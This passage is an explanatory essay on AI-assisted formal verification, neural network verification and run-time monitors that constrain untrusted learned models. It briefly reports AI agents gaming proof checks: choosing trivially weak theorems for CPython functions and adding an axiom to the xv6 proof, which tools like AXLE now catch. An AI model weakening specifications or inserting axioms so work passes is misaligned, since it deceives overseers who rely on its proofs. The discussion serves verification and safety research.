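In February 2026, AI could prove about half of a selection of seL4's theorems, one at a time. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AutoReal, a method that trains a language model on about 200,000 steps from seL4's existing proofs, each with an explanation of what the step does. The model proved 51.67% of 660 seL4 theorems whose proofs were kept out of the training data. The best earlier result was 27.06%, by GPT-4 on a different selection of 340 theorems. AutoReal's model is small enough for a company to run on its own machines, and it writes a whole proof without feedback from the proof assistant Isabelle on each step.

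The test was much easier than proving a kernel from scratch. The model received each theorem with the definitions and lemmas it was likely to need, which people had already worked out. In one example, it had to prove that every capability a function returns has a matching entry in the kernel's tables, and its input included the lemma for extending a fact about one item to a whole list. The model also didn't have to establish the invariants, which had taken much of the human effort on seL4.

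Other projects soon used AI to write proofs in bulk. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (April 2026) describes how a Microsoft team used language models to verify about 50 textbook algorithms and data structures, producing more than 100,000 lines of proof within weeks. In *CompCert4Lean* (2026), parallel coding agents ported CompCert to Lean in six weeks. The original had taken several person-years, but the agents had its finished proof to follow. The xv6 kernel proof, which took 102 days, had no earlier proof to follow.

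### Signal's encryption library

AlphaProof Code, a system from Google DeepMind, has extended AI-written proof to a much larger program. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, used it to verify the compiled code of libsignal, the library that encrypts messages in the Signal app. That code is 560 kilobytes, or about 140,000 64-bit Arm instructions, according to Antipov (2026) in *Шифрование Signal прошло математическую проверку Google. Но вопросы к безопасности остались*. The xv6 kernel has one-sixteenth as many instructions.

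An AI agent first helped the researchers turn Signal's security goals into specifications in Lean, and people reviewed every specification. A team of other agents then wrote the proofs on their own, using a mathematical description of the processor's instructions. The system accepted a proof only if Lean could check it against the approved specification. Five people ran the project, which took four weeks and produced about 6.5 million lines of proof.

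The theorems concern what an attacker can learn or forge, and two of them are about stolen keys. Signal keeps replacing its keys through a mechanism called a ratchet. In a simplified version, every message has its own key, and each key comes from the previous one through a function H that is easy to compute but very hard to reverse:

kₙ₊₁ = H(kₙ).

A thief who steals k₅ can compute k₆ but not k₄, so earlier messages stay secret. Cryptographers call this forward secrecy. The two phones also mix fresh secrets into their keys from time to time. The thief does not know these secrets, so later messages become secret again, which is called post-compromise security. However good the design, forward secrecy fails if the program does not delete k₄ after using it. Most earlier work on protocols like Signal's covered only the design and could not have caught such a mistake.

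The researchers used two kinds of proof. A symbolic proof assumes that nobody can break the encryption without the key. A computational proof is more realistic, because it shows that an attacker with bounded computing power has only a limited chance of success. The computational proofs cover the ratchet and the handshake, in which two phones agree on their first key, but only against attackers with ordinary computers. For attackers with quantum computers, a symbolic proof shows that the handshake stays secret.

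To test the system, the researchers put two old bugs back into copies of the code. One made the library store an insecure session, and the other interfered with checking a public key when two people reconnected. In both cases the agents proved that the program violated a security theorem. Such a proof is more informative than a failure to prove the theorem, which might only mean that the agents weren't good enough. The project found no new flaws in libsignal, but Antipov reports that it did find 15 gaps and errors in an earlier mathematical analysis of one of Signal's ratchets.

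EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that the researchers verified a small command-line program linked with the library, rather than the Signal app, and only for conversations between two people. VPNLab.io's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026) lists group chats, the phone apps, leaks through timing or power use, and key generation among the things they left out. The theorems would therefore still be true if a faulty generator produced predictable keys that let an attacker read every message.

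The theorems are also narrower than seL4's, which cover everything the kernel does. A proof of secrecy, for example, would hold even for a version of libsignal that never sent a message.

### Sixteen percent of CPython

CPython is the program that runs almost all Python code. It has hundreds of thousands of lines of C, a large standard library and no precise specification, so in practice "Python" means whatever CPython does. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, had AI agents copy its functions into Lean. An agent rewrites a function line by line, runs the copy and the real Python on at least 50,000 difficult inputs, and then proves a theorem about the copy. A second agent looks for faults in the work. By 9 November, 4,071 functions had passed, about 16% of the code in CPython that has anything to check.

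One of them calculates how many numbers Python will count through, starting at lo and stopping before it reaches hi, in steps of a given size. If lo < hi and the step is positive, the answer is

1 + (hi − 1 − lo) / step,

with the division rounded down. From 0 to 10 in steps of 3, this gives 1 + 9/3 = 4, for the numbers 0, 3, 6 and 9. The agents proved that this function always gives the right count, and so does the slower version that CPython uses for very large numbers.

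A weak theorem is easier to prove. For example, "if the function returns a number, the number is at least zero" holds even for a function that always crashes. In Andrews and Zhang's first attempt, the agents had to prove at least one thing about every function, and they often chose theorems like this. All the proofs were correct, but fewer than half of the functions checked in a separate review passed, and in one file only 21% did. The reviewing agent now checks whether a broken version of the function could also satisfy the theorem. In one file of 142 functions, none passed the first review and 135 passed the fifth.

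The work has led to 418 bug reports, and about 55 of the bugs let ordinary code crash Python or corrupt memory. But it gives a much weaker guarantee than seL4's proof, because only tests check that the Lean copies match the real program. In the copy of one JSON encoder, for example, requests for memory always succeed, and the agents proved a theorem that is false of the real encoder. The theorems also cover individual functions. This avoids the quadratic effort of proving invariants for the whole program, but it leaves most of how the functions work together unproved.

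### Lines of proof

| Program | Code covered | Lines of proof | Ratio | What people can rely on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, 2009 | 8,700 lines of C | 200,000 | 23 per line | everything the kernel does |
| xv6 | 8,725 instructions, from 6,657 lines | 1.6 million | 183 per instruction, 240 per line | kernel invariants on eight cores |
| libsignal | 140,000 instructions | 6.5 million | 46 per instruction | selected security properties |
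| CPython | 4,071 functions | 613,318, including the copies | 151 per function | separate facts about each function |

The figures are rough. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) puts the Signal proof at "over three million lines", about half the figure in the technical paper. Still, both figures are far below what the square rule would predict from xv6. libsignal has 16 times as many instructions as xv6, so if proof length grew with the square of program size, it would have needed 256 times as much proof, or about 400 million lines. xv6 needed four times as much proof per instruction as libsignal, probably because its proof has to allow for eight cores acting in any order. Proof length seems to depend more on what is being proved and how tangled the code is than on the number of instructions.

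### When nobody reads the proof

Nobody needs to read all 6.5 million lines of proof if the parts of the project that the proof depends on are sound. The Signal theorems depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description, one for every 250 lines of proof. The xv6 theorem depends on about 25,600 lines, almost as many for a much smaller program. A processor description doesn't get longer when the program does, so people may not have to read much more as programs grow. The description must be accurate, though, because an error in it affects every proof that uses it.

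People also have to check that the agents proved the theorem they were given. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) points out that Lean's acceptance of a proof does not show that the agent kept the intended statement. Lean lets a file add axioms and define its own notation, so an agent could make the theorem easier without appearing to change it. *AXLE* (2026) describes a service that prevents this by keeping the approved theorem in a separate file. The service rejects a proof if its theorem differs from the approved one or if it uses any axiom outside a list of three standard ones. This check would have caught the axiom that an agent added to the xv6 proof.

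No such tool can check whether the approved theorem was worth proving. In the Signal project, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 helped draft the specifications, and Gemini agents wrote the proofs. Drafting by AI saves time, but reviewers still have to notice what a draft leaves out. CPython shows how easily specification can go wrong when agents choose the theorems themselves. Putting old bugs back into libsignal tested the specifications as well as the agents.

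The program that checks the proofs must also be right. In May 2026, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero described using AI to verify cryptographic code written in Rust (*A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*). They reasoned that because Lean checks every proof, "AI output cannot compromise soundness". That is true only if Lean's checker has no errors. On 1 and 24 August, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, published accounts of bugs in the checker that could make it accept invalid proofs. He writes that AI agents are very effective at finding such flaws.

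Lean's developers responded by adding more checkers. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) announced in October that Lean's users can run a finished proof through four checkers besides the official one. ("Kernel" here means a proof checker, not part of an operating system.) Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, and proved it consistent under close human supervision. The theorem is that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, an interpretation that makes all of it true. A contradiction has no model, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of one, provided that set theory is consistent.

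The argument is partly circular because Lean's official checker checked the proof about con-leche. But con-leche could accept a contradiction only if the official checker had missed an error in that proof and the error hid a real bug in con-leche. Problems are more likely to come from the compiler and runtime that con-leche depends on. An AI agent testing the lean-zip library had already found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime. Joachim Breitner, who supervised the work, therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and prove that the translation, con-ron, refines con-leche's algorithm. A bug that made both checkers accept a false proof would probably have to occur in two unrelated compilers or runtimes.

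Isabelle offers a similar precaution for seL4. Klein and colleagues note that it can export a proof for a small, separate program to check.

### Is size still the limit?

The software on the devices that Sandia's engineers have in mind is small enough to be proved correct. A controller with a 100-kilobyte boot image has less than a fifth as much code as the Signal program, and its logic is simpler than a kernel's.

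Proof size is still an obstacle for the largest programs. At seL4's ratio of proof to code, an operating system with 30 million lines of C would need about 700 million lines of proof. De Moura writes that the longest Lean projects now exceed 50 million lines, and that the current way of running separate checkers does not scale to them. Con-leche can check Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library of 2.5 million lines, in about 100 seconds, but much larger projects will need ways to recheck only what has changed. Computing costs may also matter. Google has not said what the Signal proof cost, but according to VPNLab.io, the company says the method is computationally demanding.

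Chaudhuri and colleagues on the Signal project write that AI can make proof practical for real-world systems, but Chaudhuri also said there is "a long distance to go" before it covers all software.

Between these extremes, the limit is increasingly whether anyone can write down what the program should do. Signal was a favourable case because cryptographers had spent years defining what a secure messaging protocol must guarantee, and the project could build on earlier proofs about its design. The team working on CPython had AI, a proof checker and the complete source code, but no such definition, and it spent much of its effort finding theorems worth proving.

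## Can the same kind of proof be made for a learned model?

A learned model is a program, usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on numbers fitted to data rather than on rules that a person wrote. A network may have a few hundred of these numbers, called parameters, or many billions. The number of parameters is a poor predictor of what anyone can prove about a network. Tools have proved properties of one with 138 million parameters and failed on many questions about others with fewer than 80,000. This is evidence against the common explanation that learned models lack proofs because they are too large. If that explanation were right, reducing the work needed for proofs should eventually solve the problem, as it is starting to do for ordinary software.

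The code that runs a network is not the obstacle. It mostly multiplies and adds, and its logic is simpler than a kernel's. Let N(W, x) be the output that a network with parameters W should give for the input x. A proof of the code would establish that

the program's output for W and x = N(W, x), for every W and x.

This would rule out crashes and memory errors. But the theorem holds for every choice of parameters W, so it applies equally to a network with random parameters and a well-trained one. An engineer who wants to know whether a network recognises pedestrians has to prove something about that network's particular W.

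### Why checking a network can take so long

A ReLU network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by parameters, adds them up with a constant to get a number z, and outputs

ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

The neuron is active if z is positive and inactive otherwise. Fixing which neurons are active makes the network a linear function, and standard methods can check its properties quickly. But n neurons have up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive, as Katz and colleagues explain in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017). They studied ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each network has 300 neurons, so it has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

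In *Reluplex* (2017), the same group showed that checking a ReLU network is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. The reason is that a network can encode a logic puzzle. The puzzle, known as 3-SAT, consists of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", and asks whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. Let each input of the network be a number between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. For this clause, a neuron computes

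ReLU(1 − x₁ − (1 − x₂) − x₃),

which is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The inputs must not take values such as 0.3, so two more neurons for each variable compute

ReLU(xᵢ) − ReLU(2xᵢ − 1),

which is 0 when xᵢ is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The network adds up all these numbers. Its output can be 0 only if the puzzle has a solution, so anyone who could quickly check whether the output is always positive could quickly solve every such puzzle. Unless P = NP, no method can do this for all networks in a time that grows only as a power of their size.

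Ordinary programs are harder to check in general than ReLU networks. No algorithm can check every program, however long it runs, but a checker for ReLU networks always finishes eventually because the networks have no loops. Engineers could still prove seL4 correct because they did not need a method that works for every program.

Hard problems of this kind also have many easy cases. VNN-COMP, an annual contest for tools that check neural networks, includes 100 logic puzzles encoded as networks, with up to 100 variables each. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that four tools solved all 100 puzzles.

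### Bounding a network by hand

Most tools avoid trying every combination by calculating limits on what each neuron can output. Take a network with one input x, between −1 and 1, and two neurons:

p = ReLU(x), q = ReLU(−x), y = 2(p + q) − 1.

p + q is the distance of x from zero, so y always lies between −1 and 1. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.

The simplest method records an interval for each quantity. Both p and q lie between 0 and 1, so p + q lies between 0 and 2, and y lies between −1 and 3. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the property. The intervals don't record that p and q depend on the same x, so they allow both to equal 1, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at once.

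The looseness grows with depth. Because the true output has the same range as the input, the engineer can feed it into a second identical layer, and so on. After k layers, the interval method gives an upper limit of 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1:

| Layers | True range of output | Interval bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 to 1 | −1 to 3 |
| 2 | −1 to 1 | −1 to 7 |
| 3 | −1 to 1 | −1 to 15 |
| 10 | −1 to 1 | −1 to 2,047 |

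One remedy is to split the problem by the sign of x. If x is at least 0, then q = 0 and p lies between 0 and 1, so y lies between −1 and 1. The same bound on y holds if x is at most 0. Two cases therefore prove the property for one layer, but each further layer doubles the number of cases, so ten layers need 1,024.

A better remedy is to remember how each neuron depends on the input. If z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the graph of ReLU never rises above the straight line that joins its two ends:

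ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l).

For x between −1 and 1, this gives p ≤ (x + 1)/2 and q ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding these cancels x and leaves p + q ≤ 1, so y ≤ 1. This bound is exact and stays so at any depth without splitting.

Real networks are rarely this convenient. The lines usually leave some slack, which builds up from layer to layer. According to the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), methods based on such approximations "can make stupid mistakes" but work well in practice. The best tools combine bounds with splitting, in a procedure known as branch and bound:

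1. The tool searches for an input that violates the property. If it finds one, the property is false.
2. Otherwise it calculates bounds on the output. If everything within them is acceptable, the property is true.
3. If the bounds are too loose, the tool picks a neuron that could be either active or inactive, treats the two cases separately, and repeats the procedure for each.

How long the proof takes depends on how many neurons can switch and how loose the bounds are. A small change to a picture may switch very few neurons even in a huge network.

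### How large a network can tools check?

VNN-COMP's organisers run every tool on hardware of equal cost, with a time limit for each question. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. α,β-CROWN, developed by a team led from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, won in 2026. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The table shows its results on some of the networks.

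| Network | Parameters | Questions | True | False | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, which classifies photographs | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 each | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 each | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
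| Controller for a small drone | 275 | 80 | 68 | 12 | 0 |

For each property of VGG-16, the tool proved that no permitted change to a picture would alter the network's answer. The permitted changes ranged from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. The result is a theorem about a large network, but it covers only images close to one photograph.

The largest network in the contest has not grown recently. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists the same VGG-16 network and vision transformers. Fewer than half of the participants voted to include either in the main track in 2025, but at least half did in 2026, so more teams now think they can handle these networks.

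Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, are harder to bound because they multiply together quantities that each depend on the input. The two in the contest have only two or three layers and classify about 60% of pictures correctly, yet α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of the 200 properties. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200. But the contest's designers had removed almost every property they knew to be false, so this test would rarely catch a tool that wrongly answers "true". The organisers also marked ten of ACT's other answers as incorrect.

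Researchers have obtained some guarantees for larger transformers by asking narrower questions. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads in GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters. Attention heads determine which words the model draws information from, and earlier work had identified two that detect repeated words. They took 60 sentences and allowed the numbers that represent the words to shift by up to 0.0005. They proved that one head's main target stayed the same in all 60 sentences, but could prove this for the other head in only one sentence.

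Even shifts of 0.001 to 0.002 are only 3 to 7% of the distance to the nearest different word, so the certified neighbourhood of a sentence contains no other sentence. For results that span several layers, the group also estimates part of the error by sampling and multiplies that estimate by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2, which is good engineering practice but weaker than a proof.

The tools also do not give the same assurance as a proof assistant, because an engineer who relies on α,β-CROWN has to trust a large, unproved program that runs on a graphics card. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 contest gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as incorrect, and α,β-CROWN gave one of these answers. The organisers want to eventually require a checkable proof whenever a tool declares a property true. Loading the network into a proof assistant instead is impractical. Daggitt (2026) warns,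 in slides on specifying such properties, that even writing the network down may crash the assistant.

The theorems also usually concern an idealised network. Many tools treat arithmetic as exact, but real computers round after each operation, and different chips and software may round differently. Ladner and colleagues explain that a counterexample very close to the boundary may be valid on one system and not on another. The contest fixes one version of the software so that everyone gets the same verdict. An engineer would have to include the rounding in the proof, much as the xv6 proof includes details of the processor.

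### Looking for structure in a trained network

The proof that seL4 is correct relied on its designers' knowledge of why the kernel worked, which they could state as invariants, rather than on brute computation. A trained network has no designer in this sense. Training adjusts its parameters until the outputs are right often enough, and nothing in that process creates modules with short specifications.

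But a network may still contain an algorithm that researchers can discover after training. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out from a network's parameters how it does its task. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* whether such an explanation can serve in place of the missing invariants.

The researchers trained 151 tiny transformers, each from a different random start, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has 8,320 parameters, based on the dimensions they give. On average the models were right 99.92% of the time. They found that the models give each number a weight, which grows about 3.4 times with each step up in value, and then mostly copy the numbers with the most weight. Given 7, 3, 20 and 21, a typical model puts about 77% of the weight on 21 and almost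 all the rest on 20, so it answers 21.

There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs, so a computer can try them all. The researchers wanted shorter proofs that would still work if the task were too large for this. One of these proofs uses the fact that the order of the numbers hardly matters. It examines only inputs with at most three different numbers, and shows that these limit how badly the model can do on the rest. Shorter proofs rely on more of the explanation:

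| Proof | Calculations | Average accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Examine inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The proof that guarantees 95.3% needs about four million times fewer calculations than trying every input, so understanding a network can replace computation. But the guarantee is weaker because the explanation is incomplete. Besides the mechanism the researchers understood, the models contain small irregular contributions that look like noise. These do little harm in practice because they tend to cancel. Unless there is a reason they must cancel, the guarantee has to cover the case where they all push the answer the wrong way.

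Suppose 10,000 contributions each move the result up or down by 0.01. If their directions are independent and random, the total is typically about 1, because the total of random errors grows with the square root of their number. In the worst case it is 100. In a deeper network, the next layer can amplify the worst case further. With a cruder bound on the noise, one of the short proofs guaranteed an accuracy of only about 0.0003%. Gross and colleagues identify these "compounding structureless errors" as a key obstacle to extending the method.

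Later researchers have also used compact proofs to judge explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which cites work by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues, describes them as a test of how accurate and simple an explanation is. A better explanation gives a shorter proof or a stronger guarantee. The test is useful for interpretability even if nobody relies on the guarantee for safety.

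Unlike seL4's guarantee, this one concerns average accuracy, so a model that meets the 95.3% bound could still be wrong once in every 21 inputs. Even the exhaustive check shows that the models are wrong about once in 1,250 inputs on average, so no proof could show that such a model is always right. When the seL4 proof exposed a defect, a programmer could correct the faulty line, but developers usually have to retrain a network, which may remove one error and introduce others.

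seL4's designers also wrote the kernel to make it easier to prove, and researchers can do something similar with networks. In certified training, the training process rewards a network for having outputs that are easy to bound. Ladner and colleagues include several of these networks, which classify small photographs into ten categories. One gets 83.5% of its test pictures right, but α,β-CROWN could prove that the answer was right and would survive tiny changes for only 66.0%. When the permitted changes were four times as large, a network trained for them got only 57.2% right, and the tool could certify 35.5%. Making a kernel provable cost seL4 little speed, but making these networks provable costs a good deal of their usefulness.

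### What should the specification require?

Even a perfect checking tool needs a property to check. For an early-warning system, the obvious one is

if the sensor picture shows a missile launch, report a launch; otherwise, do not.

A person can understand a requirement that refers to whether a picture "shows a missile launch", but a prover cannot use it because nobody has defined that phrase in terms of pixel values. People train a network for the task because they cannot write such a definition.

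Researchers therefore often prove robustness instead. If f(x) is the network's answer for a picture x, robustness means that for every picture x′,

no value in x′ differs from x by more than ε  ⟹  f(x′) = f(x).

The theorem covers a vast number of pictures, but they all look the same to a person. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If each can stay the same or move one step up or down, there are 3³⁰⁷², or about 10¹⁴⁶⁶, variants. The theorem does not establish that f(x) was right, and it does not apply to a picture of something else. The radar at Thule mistook the rising moon for an attack. Proving that a detector is robust around every recorded picture of a missile would not show how it responds to the moon.

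Specifications are much easier to write when the inputs already have a physical meaning. An ACAS Xu network receives five numbers, which describe the distance to another aircraft, its direction and heading, and the speeds of both. It gives a score to each of five pieces of advice, such as "clear of conflict" or a strong turn to the left, and the lowest score wins. Engineers can therefore write a rule such as:

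if the other aircraft is close, directly ahead and approaching, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score.

Once "close", "ahead" and "approaching" have exact limits, this is a complete mathematical statement. It covers every situation within those limits, not only those near one example. The first attempts to check such rules took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 questions within a limit of 116 seconds each.

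The ten rules are still not a full specification. Most situations in the air fall outside them, so a network could obey every rule and still give bad advice. The rules also assume that the five numbers are right. But they show that learning itself is not the difficulty. The drone controller in VNN-COMP is similar, because stability is a mathematical property, though the proof represents the drone's motion with another small network trained to imitate it.

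For networks that process pictures or language, researchers have tried to link what an input means to the numbers that represent it. Arjomandbigdeli and Bak contributed a VNN-COMP problem about a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. A second network takes four numbers and generates the runway picture that the camera should capture. The numbers are the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading angle, and two that represent changes in the surroundings. Joining the two networks turns a question about pictures into one about four numbers, and nine tools settled all 60 questions.

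This is ingenious, but the result depends on the generator. Let G be the set of pictures that it can produce for a given position, and R the set that a real camera could take there. A theorem about G applies to the real aircraft only if

R ⊆ G.

Hardware models must meet the same condition, but it is much harder to meet here because two numbers cannot describe every combination of rain, shadow, dirt and parked vehicles. A generator for missile warnings would have to cover every way a launch could look and everything else the sensors could detect, such as the moon.

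The sentence classifiers show the same problem with language. One of them is meant to recognise when a person asks whether they are talking to a robot. The contest's designers took each such question, generated rewordings that kept its meaning, and used a language model to turn each version into 30 numbers, which give a point in 30 dimensions. They then drew the smallest box around these points and asked whether the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 checks of this kind and found that in 662 of them a classifier gives a wrong answer somewhere in the box. Such an error may be harmless, because a point in the box may not correspond to any sentence. A proof may also fail to cover what someone actually types, because a new rewording may fall outside the box.

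### The debate over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to make proof the basis of AI safety in general. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues propose combining three things: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof, or at least a bound on the probability of harm. If M(a) is the set of outcomes that the world model allows after an AI system takes action a, and S is the set of safe outcomes, the verifier has to show that

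M(a) ⊆ S.

Dalrymple also designed Safeguarded AI, a research programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, around this idea. The approach does not necessarily require anyone to understand the AI system's parameters, because the proof can be about what the system proposes to do.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that nobody can supply the world model. Physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even if they did, a prover would need far more accurate data about the present state of the world than anyone could collect. Dickson adds that engineers have known about these limits for decades and is puzzled that leading advocates mostly dismiss them.

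In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes the same case about biology. Some proposals would require people to specify which biological effects are harmful, which Hatfield-Dodds compares to demanding "a thousand years of progress in microbiology" as well as quantum chemistry.

In a reply to Dickson in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an advocate accepts that the transition to provably safe systems would be very hard, but expects both the need for proofs and the technology for producing them to change quickly. The advocate thinks people should design systems so that their safety can be verified, as Sandia's engineers do with weapon controllers.

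A world model has to allow everything that can happen, but it may also allow more. Dickson's argument is therefore too strong if it means that the model must be complete. For example, an engineer can prove that two aircraft will stay apart without predicting the wind, as long as the proof covers every wind up to some limit. This approach works when a rough model is enough to separate safe outcomes from unsafe ones.

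This approach fails when the difference between safe and harmful outcomes depends on details that nobody understands. For example, people might want a proof that a new DNA sequence proposed by an AI system is harmless. A cautious model has to include every effect that biologists cannot rule out. Some of those effects are harmful, so the predicted outcomes M(a) are not contained in the safe set S, and the proof fails even if the sequence is safe. A less cautious model might make the proof succeed by leaving out the effect that matters. The critics therefore have the stronger argument about AI systems that act freely in the world, while the advocates have the stronger argument about machines whose dangers are mechanical and few. Dalrymple and colleagues also aim to cover the first kind of system, so they would need an example of a useful world model for a domain as messy as biology.

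### What cheaper proofs can and cannot change

AI has already made it easier to build tools that check networks. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak at Stony Brook University used the coding agent Claude Code to build Vibecheck, the runner-up in VNN-COMP 2026, in two months. It settled 3,108 questions in the main track, only 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN, and the organisers marked none of its answers as incorrect. AI agents could also help to prove such a tool correct, or to write a small proved program that checks its results. Either would reduce how much an engineer has to trust. For the hardest problems, the tool would still have to search through an exponentially growing number of cases, however easy it was to write.

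Agents may also help with the lack of structure. Gross and colleagues devised 102 proof strategies for one toy task, and an agent could try many more. But someone first has to find the algorithm inside the network, which largely means choosing the right abstractions. The agents that worked on xv6 left that choice to the researchers, who knew their kernel better than anyone knows a large network. The network may also contain no concise algorithm, in which case better agents would not help.

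Making proofs easier to produce helps least with writing the specification. An agent can suggest a definition of "shows a missile launch", but people could test it only against pictures they had already judged, which is also how they test the network. A proof that the network matches the definition would then shift their trust from the network to a definition that is no better tested.

AI can sometimes avoid the difficulty by writing ordinary software for a task, along with a proof, so no learned model is needed when the software runs. Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours this approach but does not consider it a substitute for work on AI safety, partly because people who gave up generally capable AI for it would be at a competitive disadvantage. The approach also works only for tasks that someone can specify. An agent could write a controller that keeps a switch open until it receives the right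 signal, and prove it correct, but it could not do the same for a program that recognises a launch.

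## What can a small proved kernel guarantee about a system that contains a learned model?

Engineers can limit the effects of a learned model's errors even when they cannot prove the model correct. The model runs as an untrusted program, and a much smaller program controls which of its outputs take effect. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, call this the safe use of AI, as opposed to safe AI. They consider aligning an opaque model intractable and would treat it as a black box with external checks.

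The checks are useless if the model can get around them. On an ordinary operating system, a bug in the model's software might let an attacker overwrite the program that does the checking. seL4's integrity theorem rules this out, as long as its assumptions hold and the security policy gives the model no write access to the checker. The engineer then has to show that the checker itself is correct.

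### Run-time assurance

Aviation engineers call this arrangement run-time assurance. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe several versions, of which the simplest is the Simplex architecture:

1. A primary controller proposes a command. It can be a neural network or a human pilot, and nobody needs to have verified it.
2. A monitor predicts where the command would take the aircraft, and checks whether a simple backup controller could still keep it safe from there.
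3. If so, a switch passes the command on. If not, the switch uses the backup controller's command instead.
4. Once the danger is over, the switch returns control to the primary controller, although in some systems a person has to approve this.

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) works this way. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. This is the only manoeuvre it uses. The system continuously predicts the path that the manoeuvre would follow, and acts when that path comes too close to the terrain on its map, whatever the cause of the dive.

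A car driving towards a wall shows how engineers can prove such a system safe without knowing anything about the primary controller. If the car is moving at v metres per second and its brakes can slow it by a metres per second every second, it needs v²/2a metres to stop. At a distance d from the wall, it is safe only if

v² / 2a ≤ d.

Let a = 8, and suppose a neural network proposes an acceleration every tenth of a second. The car is 30 metres from the wall, moving at 20 metres per second, and the network proposes to speed up by 2 metres per second every second. A tenth of a second later, the car would be 27.99 metres away and need 25.50 metres to stop, so the monitor allows this. The network then proposes the same acceleration. This time the car would be 25.96 metres away and need 26.01 metres, so the monitor rejects the command and the backup controller brakes. The car stops about 2.5 metres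 from the wall.

The general proof is by induction. Suppose the car can stop in time now. The monitor accepts the next command only if the car will still be able to stop in time afterwards. If the monitor rejects the command, the car brakes, and it can still stop in time because every metre it travels while braking shortens the distance it needs by a metre. The proof doesn't depend on the network, so developers can retrain or replace the network without repeating the proof.

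The proof depends on the value of the braking deceleration, a. If ice reduced a to 2 metres per second squared, the car would need 102 metres to stop and would hit the wall at about 17 metres per second, even though the monitor met its specification.

Researchers have now used the Simplex architecture with learned controllers on real machines. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on a wheeled robot whose primary controller had learned to follow a path by imitation. The monitor's decisions took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, which is less than a tenth of the time between commands.

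The harder problem was avoiding excessive caution. Engineers can rarely calculate exactly which states a backup controller can recover from. If their estimate includes too many states, the system is unsafe, and if it includes too few, the switch takes control away unnecessarily. Jäger and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing among several backup controllers and calculating the safe region for the robot's current circumstances.

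Needless interventions can also make a system less safe. One pilot told researchers studying Auto GCAS that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off. Its designers therefore ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot.

### A helicopter under attack

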